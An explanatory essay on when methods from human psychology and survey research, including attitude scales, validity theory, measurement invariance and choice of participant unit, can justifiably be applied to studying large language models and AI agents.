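# Applying human social-science methods to AI agents: when it is justified

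## Human research methods, AI agents and three kinds of claim

Social scientists study people by asking them questions, running experiments on them, and building theories of why they think and act as they do. Since the early 2020s, researchers have applied the same methods to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They give models personality and attitude questionnaires, try to argue them out of their stated opinions, and have them play the part of people in simulated experiments. The methods are easy to apply because a model will answer almost any question a researcher would put to a person, but the answers are harder to interpret. Chianese (2025), in *The Challenging Adaptation of Research Methods from Human Subjects to AI Systems*, argues that AI systems can never be fully equivalent to human subjects, and that they need a hybrid category because they do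 not quite fit among cultural products either.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a typical case. Six language models chose between a supporting and an opposing statement on each of 51 political questions, on topics such as gun control, abortion and the death penalty. A model then read a political text of up to 80,000 words, summarised the parts that captured its spirit, and answered the same question again. Half the texts leaned conservative and half progressive. The stated positions of xAI's Grok 4 shifted by 27.2 percent, those of OpenAI's GPT-5 by 13.5 percent, and those of the smaller GPT-OSS-120B by 6.7 percent. The answers tended to move towards the politics of the text.

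If a person did this, most of us would say the book had persuaded them, at least temporarily. What, if anything, has changed in the model?

### How social scientists measure attitudes and try to change them

*Attitudes and Attitude Change* (Albarracin and Shavitt, 2018) defines an attitude as a person's evaluation of something on a scale from favourable to unfavourable. Earlier psychologists included a readiness to act in the definition. The modern definition leaves action out because someone can like a candidate without voting for them, and researchers now treat the link between attitude and action as an empirical question. For a language model, "attitude" can refer to the evaluation expressed in the model's output, without implying anything about an inner state.

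Researchers usually measure attitudes by self-report, which means asking people about them. Respondents rate their agreement with a statement, often on a five- or seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" (a Likert scale). Researchers prefer to average the ratings of several statements, since the wording of any single statement can affect the answers.

Some people agree with whatever they read, a habit that psychologists call acquiescence. Researchers use reverse-worded items to catch it. *Construct-irrelevant item attributes*, a paper on personality scales, gives two self-esteem items as an example: "I feel that I have a number of good qualities" and "I feel I do not have much to be proud of". On a five-point scale, the researcher scores the reversed item as six minus the answer. Someone who marks 5 on both gets a 5 and a 1, which average to 3, the midpoint. Elek, Cígler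 and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items*, trace the practice to Likert, who wanted half of a scale's items to be reversed. They also warn against treating every mismatch as a mistake, since a person of average height can sensibly disagree with both "I am tall" and "I am short".

When people are asked the same question twice, their answers can change simply because they thought it over or marked the scale carelessly the first time. To isolate the effect of a persuasive message, researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment group, which gets the message, or a control group, which does not, and compare how far each group moves. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything else. If the treatment group moves 0.8 points and the control group moves 0.3, researchers attribute 0.5 points to the message.

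Much depends on what the control group does. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), participants discussed feminism aloud with a chatbot, while the control group recorded their own views without one. This separates the chatbot's influence from the effect of thinking about feminism, although a short recording differs a lot from a ten-minute conversation. A matched control resembles the treatment in length, turns and tone but lacks the ingredient under test. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, where the control group also chatted with an AI model, but on neutral subjects such as recycling.

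Messages and programmes usually have small effects on people's attitudes. Albarracin and Shavitt put the typical change at about d = 0.22, where d is the difference between the average scores of people who did and did not receive the message or programme, divided by the standard deviation (spread) of the scores. At that size, roughly 59 percent of those who received it hold a more favourable attitude than the median person who did not.

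Changing people's intentions ("I intend to exercise five times a week") is different from changing their actions. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) reports that intentions account for only 18 to 23 percent of the variation in behaviour across reviews. Experiments that produce medium-to-large changes in intention produce only small-to-medium changes in action. Intention and a person's sense of control together explained 26 percent of the variation in exercise when people reported their own exercise, but only 12 percent when researchers measured it objectively. A good part of the apparent link may therefore come from comparing one self-report with another.

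Hackenburg and colleagues found something similar for political persuasion. In their second study, a conversation with a persuasive AI model raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the conversation that shifted attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across fifteen conditions in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, though fifteen data points are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The comparison of strategies is more informative. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to shift their attitudes, but it was the worst of eight ways to get a signature.

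### What happens when a language model answers

A language model takes in text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) comes next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of mostly human writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that writing well. The writing includes political argument of every kind. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) points out that it also includes the standard psychological questionnaires, so a coherent personality profile may result from training on the test.

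Further training turns this text predictor into an assistant. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This is partly why chatbots are obliging. According to Lin, it can also make models tend to agree and to give socially approved answers. Models have agreed both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts, a pattern that reverse-worded items are designed to detect.

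Models usually *sample* their answers, drawing each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The same question can therefore get different answers in two fresh conversations, even though neither has any memory of the other. Suppose a model chooses "support" nine times in ten. If it is asked twice in this way, with nothing in between, its two answers will differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent of the time. Any count of changed answers should be compared with the rate expected from chance alone. Chance probably doesn't explain all the changes in Geng and colleagues' reading experiment, though, because random changes go equally often in each direction and their models drifted towards whichever side the text was on.

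The other fact concerns the context window, the text that the model has as its input at a given moment, including the conversation so far and any documents. Talking to a model does not ordinarily alter its weights. Geng and colleagues build this into their definition, which compares p(y | x, ∅), the probability of answer y to question x with nothing before it, with p(y | x, c), the probability once some context c has accumulated. The same model answers both times, but with more text in its input the second time. In a new conversation, without the book or any stored notes from the earlier one, the old probabilities return. The change is a context-window effect, and no one can undo the effect of reading a book on a person in the same way.

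Text in a model's context window can change its answer without anything that resembles being convinced. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, give the example "Pretend the official language of Austria is Tagalog", placed before a question about Austria's official language. They measure persuasion as how far a context moves the model's whole distribution of answers towards a target. This measure is precise and useful, but it does not distinguish accepting an argument from following an instruction. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) uses a different check, asking the original question again without the persuasive context. If the weights are fixed and nothing of the conversation remains, the argument can no longer affect the answer, so a changed answer would point to sampling or to some leftover text.

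A model also presents a character, or persona. By default this is the developer's helpful assistant, but a prompt can specify a different one. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes the usual way to replace a human participant with a model, which is to prompt it with a description of a person or group (such as American women over 40), followed by the material a participant would see and then the questionnaire.

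Finally, a language model can act as an *agent*, which means it works in steps, using tools or memory, and does more than answer a question. Geng and colleagues turned their survey question on immigration into an agent task. The agent staffs a simulated border checkpoint, using one tool to list the applicants, another to view a summary of their documents, and a third to record its decision to approve or deny entry.

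### Reliability and validity

A *construct* is a property that researchers infer from answers or conduct rather than observe directly, such as support for strict immigration control in the border task.

*Reliability* is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when researchers repeat it or swap in equivalent items. Lin cites a test of moral dilemmas in which relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. This inconsistency matters because a measure's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A reliability of 0.40, for example, caps the correlation at about 0.63, however strong the true relationship.

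*Construct validity* is how well evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct it is named after. In one example from Geng and colleagues, a French business traveller arrives at the border with missing documents and the agent refuses entry. A second model, acting as judge, counts the refusal as support for stricter immigration controls. That may be correct, but an officer who favoured open borders might also refuse entry because the rules require it, in which case the score would measure rule-following.

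*Internal validity* is how well a study shows that the manipulation, and nothing else, caused the effect. If the company behind a model updates it without announcing it between the first question and the second, the update could explain the change in answers. In the reading experiment, the length of the text could also explain the change. Using books from both political sides helps address this, since length alone would not push answers in opposite directions. A stricter test would add an equally long and fervent book on a nonpolitical subject, such as gardening.

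*External validity* is how far a result holds for other subjects, settings, wordings and outcomes. The same reading task gave 27.2 percent for Grok 4 and 6.7 percent for GPT-OSS-120B, so "language models change their views when they read" is too broad a claim. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and results may differ for newer ones.

### Three claims from the same answers

Ong (2024) observes in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* that researchers with different aims run the same basic experiment, giving a model some input and recording the response, but draw different kinds of conclusions from it. Researchers could use the reading experiment to support a claim about the AI system, about people, or about a theory.

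A claim about the system might be that Grok 4 gives more conservative answers after reading a conservative book. To support this claim, a researcher needs repeated runs, several wordings of the question, a matched control text and a fixed version of the model, but no human data. A company worried about its assistant drifting during long sessions could act on the claim as it stands. A claim that uses a psychological word needs more evidence. To say that the book *persuaded* Grok 4, a researcher must also show that the change differs from what an instruction such as "pretend that…" would produce.

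Someone might conclude that people, too, would move to the right after reading the book. They would then be using Grok 4's answers as a silicon sample, meaning model-generated responses in place of human ones. To support the conclusion, they would need human responses to check it against and some reason to think that people and models with the same attitude would use the answer scale in the same way (measurement invariance).

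Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran such a check in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They had 391 people in Britain rate their stance on three topics, including universal basic income, read three Reddit comments on each, and rate their stance again. Six models then predicted each person's second rating from a matching persona and that person's real first rating. The researchers detected no overall bias in the predictions of five of the six models. Individual predictions were much less accurate, with average errors of 0.64 to 0.90 of a step on a five-step scale. The models also changed position more often than people did, and by smaller amounts. When they weren't given the real first ratings, they failed to reproduce people's opinions either before or after reading the comments. A correct average is therefore weak evidence that a model can stand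 in for the people it simulates.

The remaining kind of claim is about a theory that researchers use a model to simulate. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), for example, turns psychological theories of attitude change into simulated agents. Such work need not copy any real population. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) points to Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, which used a few simple rules for interaction to show how communities can separate, without representing any particular community. But anyone could inspect Schelling's rules, whereas a language model is also shaped by its training on human writing, which may include descriptions of the same experiment. It may therefore produce the expected result whether or not the theory's mechanism contributes to it.

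Even with simple rules, different rules for individuals can produce the same overall pattern, an old problem that *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) discusses as equifinality. Matching the pattern therefore does not establish the theory. For this reason, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) sets a higher standard for claims about mechanisms than for exploratory findings. Both need checks on the prompt, the random seed and the choice of model, but claims about mechanisms must also be tested against plausible alternative versions of the simulation.

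One theory is that reading changes attitudes by supplying relevant facts, and the reading experiment seems to fit it. There is some independent support for the theory in people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the conversations from which participants said they learned most also moved attitudes most (a correlation of 0.87 across conditions). Geng and colleagues blanked out as many as 200 of the sentences most closely related to each political question. If relevant facts caused the change, the models' answers should then have moved less, but they did not consistently do so. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their method for finding related sentences was rough, so this result does not refute the theory, even for models. But it leaves open the possibility that the same book could change a model's answers and a person's for different reasons.

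## Arguments for carrying a method or finding from people to AI

Psychologists cannot observe anxiety or prejudice directly, so they were interpreting people's answers without seeing the reasons behind them long before language models existed. Their theories of validity describe how to get from a score to a claim about whoever produced it, and researchers on both sides of the argument about AI rely on these theories.

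### Three theories of validity

The simplest way to validate a test is to compare its scores with an outcome it should predict, which psychologists call a criterion. An employer can check a test of manual skill against how well people later do the job. Anxiety has no criterion that everyone would accept. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed that researchers validate such a test through a *nomological network*, the set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to what can be observed. The laws may be statistical, and at least some of them must involve observations. On this account, explaining what anxiety is means stating the laws in which it occurs.

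Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The scores might reflect a tendency to be anxious or academic ambition. They also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern fits anxiety and is hard to explain by ambition. It doesn't prove that X measures anxiety, and Cronbach and Meehl hold that researchers only ever adopt a construct, without demonstrating that it is correct.

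A network can also justify using one word for very different things. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room, though they measure the two differently, because one theory covers both. This precedent could support calling both a person and a language model cautious, but it sets a high standard. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychology had only "crude, half-explicit formulations", and they defined a construct as an attribute of people. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have since tested their measures against a network, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are even for people. A researcher who gives one of those questionnaires to a model may have very little validity to carry over.

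Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* combined the older kinds of validity into a single judgement about what a score means and how people may use it. The judgement has six aspects, which researchers should examine by asking: whether the tasks cover the construct, whether respondents use the processes the theory supposes, whether the scoring fits the construct's structure, whether the meaning holds across groups and settings, whether scores relate to other measures as they should, and what happens when people act on the scores.

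According to Messick, a test can leave out part of the construct it is meant to measure, as a caution questionnaire would if it asked only about money. A test can also measure something irrelevant. One of Messick's examples is a reading test with a passage that some pupils already know, which raises their scores without showing that they read any better. A language model whose training text included a questionnaire is in much the same position as those pupils.

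Messick allows scores to describe groups, situations and objects as well as people. But a score depends partly on who is responding, so Messick treats it as an empirical question whether its meaning holds in another population. This theory does not rule out giving an AI system a human questionnaire, but a researcher cannot use it to assume that the result means what it would for a person.

A theory this broad can leave a researcher unsure where to begin. Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, offers a more practical procedure. Researchers write out the argument that leads from the responses to their intended claim and use, including all its assumptions. Then they check whether the argument is complete and each step is plausible. Brennan (2013), in *Commentary on “Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores”*, names the steps as scoring, generalisation,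 extrapolation and decision rules.

The argument should include the intended use, because that affects how good the evidence has to be. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, credits the American professional standards for testing with including both interpretation and use in one concept of validity. A questionnaire might be good enough for comparing models in a research paper but not for deciding which of them may spend money.

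### Working through "this model is cautious"

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to manage its files and pay its invoices. Someone asks the underlying model to rate its agreement with 20 statements about caution, such as "I check twice before doing something I cannot undo", and its ratings average 4.4 out of 5. The company concludes that the model is cautious and proposes to let the agent pay invoices without approval.

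The company first has to turn answers into numbers. If the model replies "As an AI, I don't take risks", a scorer who marks this as a 5 is treating a disclaimer as evidence of caution. The company therefore needs to write rules for such replies before it sees them, and its scorers need to agree when they apply the rules. It also needs a reason to average the scores. Messick criticised Kane's own analysis of an algebra placement test for not examining whether strength in some skills should make up for weakness in others. The same concern applies here, because a model can average 4.4 and still score 1 on the only statement about deleting files.

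Next, the company has to generalise from the model's answers to 20 statements in one run to its answers to other statements about caution, in other wordings and in fresh runs. Repeating the questionnaire with paraphrases, reordered options and different instructions would provide the evidence. Cronbach and Meehl mention studies that compared people's scores under the instruction "tell the truth" with their scores under "make yourself look good to an employer". They argue that if a passing influence like this changes the scores a lot, the scores are weaker evidence of how the person typically behaves. A model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation, is an influence of this kind, so the company should test the model with the prompt it will use.

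So far the claim is only about answers to questionnaires. To extend it to conduct, the company needs to watch agents at work, for example when an invoice is ambiguous or a request would delete a folder with no backup. Measuring a correlation between score and conduct requires cases that differ, so the company could test several models, or one model under several system prompts, and see whether the higher scorers check more often before acting. It should also include routine invoices that clearly ought to be paid, because if every task is dangerous, an agent that refuses everything or can't operate the payment tool will look cautious.

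Finally, the company needs a threshold for deciding how to use the agent, based on what a wrong payment costs compared with a delayed one. An agent that checks nine in ten doubtful invoices might be acceptable if a person approves the payments it prepares, but not if it works on its own. The company should also consider that developers who know about the test may train models to do well on it. Cronbach and Meehl write that if coaching improves pupils' test scores but not their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Training a model on the caution questionnaire could likewise raise its score without making it more cautious in its work.

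Whether this evidence is enough depends on what the company means by "cautious". If it means only that the agent usually checks before doing something irreversible in the accounts department, the evidence above could establish that. But the company might mean that the model has a general trait that explains the checking and would also affect how it does unfamiliar work, such as ordering medicine for a hospital. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, notes that Kane distinguishes observable attributes from theoretical constructs in this way, and holds that claims about the latter typically need a nomological network.

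Cronbach and Meehl give an example of the predictions a network makes possible. Psychologists developed one scale of a well-known personality questionnaire with hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone also scored high on it, as did professional actors. No simple description of behaviour covers both groups, yet clinicians who knew the scale would have predicted both results. Nobody has yet shown that a model's caution score supports predictions across such different settings.

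### Measurement invariance

Suppose a person and a model both score 4.4. To conclude that they are equally cautious, a researcher must assume that caution affects their answers in the same way. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, state this assumption with a standard model of how a trait produces an answer:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

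Here Xᵢ is the answer to item i, for example a rating from 1 to 5. The variable ξ (xi) is the respondent's true level of the construct, here caution, which nobody observes directly. The loading, λᵢ (lambda), is how far the answer rises when caution rises by one unit. The intercept, αᵢ (alpha), is the average answer when ξ is zero. The error term, εᵢ (epsilon), covers everything else that affects the answer, such as carelessness in a person or random sampling in a model.

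In a hypothetical example, caution is measured in standard deviations among people, with the average person at zero. For people, the intercept is 3 and the loading is 0.8, so the average person answers 3 and someone one standard deviation more cautious answers 3.8. A model has the same loading but an intercept of 3.8, perhaps because its training rewarded approved-sounding answers. When its true caution is zero, it answers 3.8. A researcher who used the human scoring would conclude that the model is one standard deviation more cautious than the average person, when the two are equally cautious.

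Unequal loadings cause a different error. If the intercept is 3 for both people and models, but the loading is 0.8 for people and 0.2 for models, then at a caution of 2 a person answers 4.6 and a model 3.4. At a caution of −2, the person answers 1.4 and the model 2.6. The model looks less cautious than an equally cautious person when caution is high, and more cautious when it is low. Unequal loadings also distort experiments. A warning that raises true caution by one unit in both will move people's answers by 0.8 and the model's by 0.2, so it will seem to have four times the effect on people.

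Sühr and colleagues use a definition of measurement invariance from the psychometrician William Meredith, which in short form is:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

X is the set of answers and g is the group, here people or models. F is the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of an answer at or below any value, and the vertical bar means "given". If the equation holds, people and models that are equally cautious have the same distribution of answers. This is a strong condition because the intercepts, loadings and scatter of the answers must all match. A weaker version, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings.

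Researchers who study attitude change may need only equal loadings, not the strong version, to compare people with models. If they subtract the answer before a message from the answer after it, the intercept cancels and the average change is λᵢ times the change in ξ. This works only if the message does not change the intercept. A long, friendly conversation could make a model more inclined to agree with any statement, which would raise its intercepts on every item without changing its attitude. Reverse-worded items would help to detect this.

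Researchers cannot observe ξ directly, so they estimate the loadings from how answers to different items vary together, using confirmatory factor analysis. Factor structures found in people have mostly fitted models' answers poorly. Even a good fit would not show that a single trait lies behind the answers, since models could reproduce the human pattern from their training text without one. Lin warns that models can look coherent on familiar questionnaires but lose that coherence when the wording or context differs from their training data.

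The same problem arises when researchers compare one model with another. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used knowledge test for AI, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If developers give a model extra training in law, its average score rises, but it would be odd to say that its general intelligence has risen. Two models with different training may therefore get the same score for different reasons.

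### The case against transfer

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the arm has no pulse, so a reading of zero would not mean what it means for a person.

Sühr and colleagues start their argument from how psychologists make a test. Psychologists choose a range of behaviour and a theory of the traits behind it, write items, and give them to a sample from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. They use the answers to estimate how each item relates to each trait, drop or rewrite the bad items, and repeat. They score individuals only after this process. A language model does not come from that population, so the estimated relations may not hold for it. The traits may not apply either, because psychologists derived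 them by studying people, who have bodies and social lives. Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score as a measurement of the human trait without first establishing that the traits and relations hold for models.

The last condition makes the argument more modest than the title suggests. Sühr and colleagues accept that no one can prove that language models lack personality. They object to inferring a human trait from the score without further evidence, and they are right. The comparison with the robot arm is less fair. We know that the arm has no pulse because we know what a pulse is physically and can look for a heart. No one has a comparable account of caution that would let us look inside a model and determine that it has none.

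Sühr and colleagues are more persuasive on how easily a model can pass for human. A study might find no significant difference between a model's average personality scores and people's. In one reference sample, human averages on the five main personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a five-point scale, close to the midpoint of 3. A model that gave the same answer to every statement would average 3 if half the items were reverse-scored, so it would look human while ignoring the content of every question. If the averages had differed, the researcher could have said that the model had an unusual personality. Neither result would have counted against the idea that the model has a personality. Sühr and colleagues borrow a phrase from Meehl, who wanted researchers to put their theories in "grave danger" of failing.

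Sühr and colleagues propose that researchers look for the dimensions along which models differ and build tests for those. Some human constructs, such as anxiety, might be meaningless for models, and some new constructs that are useful for models might be meaningless for people. But AI-specific tests will also need to be validated and calibrated, and it isn't clear what to calibrate them on. The researchers mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of which developers adapted from a small number of originals. They leave open what a representative sample of models would be, and whether a single model is more like an individual or a population.

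### The case for transfer

Language models learn from text that people wrote. People who hold one political opinion tend to hold certain others, and they react to insults, bargains and bad news in fairly regular ways. Much of this shows up in the text. A model has to pick up some of these regularities to predict the text well, so it is reasonable to expect models to respond like people in some respects, even if they are very different inside.

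Lin treats this inheritance mainly as a danger. A model that reliably scores as risk-averse or agreeable may be reproducing what is typical of its training text, so its scores could be perfectly repeatable and still not measure a psychological disposition. That is a good objection to saying that the model has the human trait, but a weaker objection to using the scores to predict how the model will behave. The company with the invoices needs to know whether its agent will check before paying, and a stable habit of checking is useful whether or not the agent learned it from accountants' memos.

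Inheritance can also help predict which human findings will carry over to AI. Lin describes work by Aher and colleagues in which language models reproduced human behaviour in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject it, and in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. The models failed to reproduce the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of many people's independent guesses to average out close to the truth. Familiar social situations have scripts that a model can learn from text. The wisdom of crowds depends on people making different mistakes, and repeated answers from one model don't provide that.

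The inheritance argument gives researchers a hypothesis about a particular model, which they still have to test. People don't always act as they write, and training text contains far more from some groups than from others. Later training also moves models away from the average of what people write, sometimes deliberately, as when a developer trains an assistant not to retaliate against rude users.

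Another argument for transfer is that we can define many constructs by what they do. Lin recommends *computational analogues*, which keep a construct's role in explaining behaviour without assuming that a model works like a person. A model's analogue of conscientiousness might be structuring its work systematically and keeping to a goal, which need not involve self-discipline. Similarly, we could call both people and software cautious if they seek more information when an action is hard to reverse, and do so more as the stakes rise.

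Researchers may choose a definition that fits whatever models already do. They will then find the construct in every model, and readers will still give the word its ordinary associations. Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces one that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the other that it does not. The remedy is to publish the definition before the results and to say which human associations it drops.

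Critics sometimes reject these arguments on the ground that language models are "just" next-token predictors. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call this style of argument "Justaism". They object that its users either don't specify which critical capacities the models lack or don't show that the models lack them. They add that language models are arguably the most predictive models of human cognition available, which would be strange if nothing in them were worth comparing with people.

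Saying that a model "predicts the next token" describes its task but leaves open what it had to learn to perform that task well. Some critics are more specific and name the capacities they think are missing. Lin argues that anxiety in people presupposes an experience of time, a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and that no one has established these for current language models. To answer Lin, someone who calls a model anxious would have to show that it has these features or that anxiety doesn't require them. Caution in the functional sense requires much less, so a researcher could reasonably call a model "cautious" but not "anxious". Success at predicting people also doesn't show that a model shares their states, since a weather model can predict rain accurately without having any of rain's physical properties.

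### How similar do the mechanisms have to be?

Lin reports a case in which matching answers were misleading. Strachan and colleagues gave people and several models a set of tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and believe. One model, LLaMA2-70B, did poorly on most of the tests but beat both the people and GPT-4 on a difficult one about faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it. The model tended to say that characters didn't know things, whatever the story. When the researchers changed the stories to imply that a character did know, the model failed to adjust. The original test could not distinguish understanding from this tendency, because both led to the right answer.

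People and AI agents could follow the same law even if their mechanisms differ. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch keep time by different means, yet we can use either to predict what the other will show. The difference matters when we want to repair one or when conditions change, since a flat battery stops only the watch.

The finding that people agree more when told that others agree could also hold for models, even if the causes differ. Lin discusses prompts such as "Everyone agrees with X. What do you think?", which can push a model towards agreement. In people, conformity involves wanting to belong and fearing exclusion, whereas a model may have learned that agreement tends to follow such sentences. A company could still use the finding to predict how its agent will react to a forged message about what the rest of the team thinks. But if people conform because they fear disapproval,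 a promise of anonymity should reduce the effect, and there is no particular reason to expect the same promise to work on the agent.

Toxicologists face a similar problem when they test chemicals on animals. To know whether rats are a good guide to people, they need to know how a chemical works in people, but if they knew that, they would hardly need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. Steel proposes comparing the two species mainly at the steps where they are likely to differ in a way that would change the result. For example, aflatoxin, a poison from mould, causes liver cancer much more readily in rats than in mice, because mice are better at neutralising the harmful substance that the liver makes from it. People are more like rats at that step, so the rat is the better guide. Toxicologists can learn this without showing that rats and people are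 alike in every other way.

For a study of persuasion, one such step is memory. A person may remember a convincing article next week, but an article in a model's context window stops affecting the model when the conversation ends. Human findings about how long persuasion lasts therefore don't carry over to a model without stored notes. Findings about which arguments work best straight away might still carry over, because they don't depend on memory. If an agent saves notes between tasks, the researcher would need to check what it writes down and when it reads the notes back.

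The comparison with animals has limits. Rats and people inherited much of their biology from common ancestors, so a similarity in one part of the liver is some reason to expect similarity in the next. Language models resemble people because they are trained on text that people wrote. This makes similar answers likely, but it gives much less reason to expect that similar processes produce them. There is therefore less reason to expect the answers to stay similar in conditions that people rarely write about.

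A toxicologist can't test a poison on people, but anyone with access to a model can run an experiment on it directly. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers can change the order of the answer options and ask the same model the question again. When the AI system itself is the subject of study, a human finding is therefore mostly a source of ideas to test, and researchers have little need to rely on extrapolation alone. Extrapolation is harder to avoid when the model stands in for people, or when the situation of interest is too rare or dangerous to stage, such as an agent controlling real weapons.

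### Matching the evidence to the claim

Lin proposes a *dual-validity framework*, which combines theories of what a score means with the standards experimenters use for claims about cause and effect. Under this framework, more ambitious claims require more evidence. A researcher who only uses a model as a tool, say to sort survey comments into positive and negative, needs to show that it sorts them accurately and that rewording the prompt makes little difference. To describe the model as cautious, the researcher also needs evidence that the score measures caution, and must control the testing conditions. To use the model to simulate people, the researcher must also show that it matches human data, and still does when the wording, task and comparison population change. The most ambitious claim, that a model explains how human thinking works, requires evidence about the processes inside the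 model.

This is sensible advice for the company with the invoices, which can avoid the hardest questions by making a narrow claim. But the levels may not always build on each other. Lin lists as an open question whether researchers could learn something about human thinking from a model that doesn't simulate people accurately. They probably could, just as a simplified model of the economy can isolate one cause while getting the overall numbers wrong.

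Freiesleben thinks researchers should put more work into defining the construct. Kane's approach helps them check an argument from a score, but Freiesleben thinks it gives them little help in working out what "reasoning" or "morality" means for a language model. Freiesleben also rejects, as too demanding, the stricter view of the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Researchers who study the insides of models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the city of Paris, but not convincingly for anything as broad as reasoning. Lin takes the stricter requirement seriously and uses it to argue that good statistics on a questionnaire don't settle whether the score refers to anything in the model.

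Freiesleben would follow Cronbach and Meehl and write down the network of expected relationships before building any test. For reasoning, researchers would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted classification of human mental abilities. It breaks reasoning into tasks such as continuing a number sequence, and it relates reasoning to other abilities such as working memory. Researchers would design a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check whether scores across many models show the expected pattern. For example, reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores and have little relation to emotional intelligence scores. This is easier to do with models than with people, since few volunteers will take dozens of tests.

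If the pattern fails to appear, either the benchmarks are bad or the human theory doesn't fit models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is a reasonable first guess, but it could be used to protect the theory from any result. Cronbach and Meehl limit this defense by saying that someone whose test keeps producing negative results cannot keep claiming that it measures the construct.

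Lin and Freiesleben partly agree. Lin counts relations within a nomological network as one of five sources of evidence, and Freiesleben accepts that Kane's approach will become more useful once the constructs are clearer. They disagree about where to begin. Lin thinks researchers should develop computational analogues rather than start by giving models human measures and checking for a match. Freiesleben would start with the human theory and revise it as needed, because people who read that a model can reason will understand "reason" in its human sense.

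Freiesleben is right about what readers expect, and researchers can use those expectations to choose what to test. When we hear that a person supports strict immigration control, we expect them to give similar answers to differently worded questions, show some resistance to opposing arguments, and make matching choices when they have the power to decide. A researcher who makes the same claim about a model can test it for each of these. If the model's answers predict how it handles applicants at a simulated border but not what it advises a user who asks about asylum, then "supports strict immigration control" is too broad, and the researcher should report the border decisions under a narrower name.

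## Who the participant is, and how an AI study can mislead

In a survey of people, each participant is a person, and researchers rarely have to defend this. In a study of a language model, the participant could be the trained weights, the version a company offers under a product name, a persona set up by a system prompt, a conversation, or a single run. A researcher who asks Grok 4 the same question in 900 separate conversations has 900 participants if each conversation counts as a participant, but only one if the weights do.

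Researchers who ask whether AI systems could have welfare face a similar choice. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) describes proposals to treat the model, the persona or the individual instance as the subject whose interests might matter. Social scientists can leave open which of these is right, but they need to decide what their conclusion is about and then count their independent examples of it.

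### What counts as one participant

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes three units that are easy to confuse. The unit of observation is one response to one item. The experimental unit is the smallest thing the researcher samples or manipulates independently. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion.

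If the conclusion is about how one fixed version of Grok 4 answers one question, a run is a good unit of analysis, because fresh runs are close to independent draws from that version's distribution of answers. If it chooses "support" 70 percent of the time, 900 runs will give an estimate within about three percentage points of that figure. But if the researcher asks 40 questions in one conversation, each answer becomes part of the input for the next. Lin compares this to one person reading 40 sentences, which gives 40 observations but only one participant.

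To draw a conclusion about a type of persona, such as a cautious accountant, a researcher needs to test several descriptions of that persona, because any one of them may contain a phrase with an odd effect. When simulated agents talk to each other, the whole simulation is usually one observation, because each agent reacts to what the others wrote. If an agent keeps notes between tasks, its runs are not independent either, so the researcher has to wipe the notes after each run or treat the agent's whole history as one observation.

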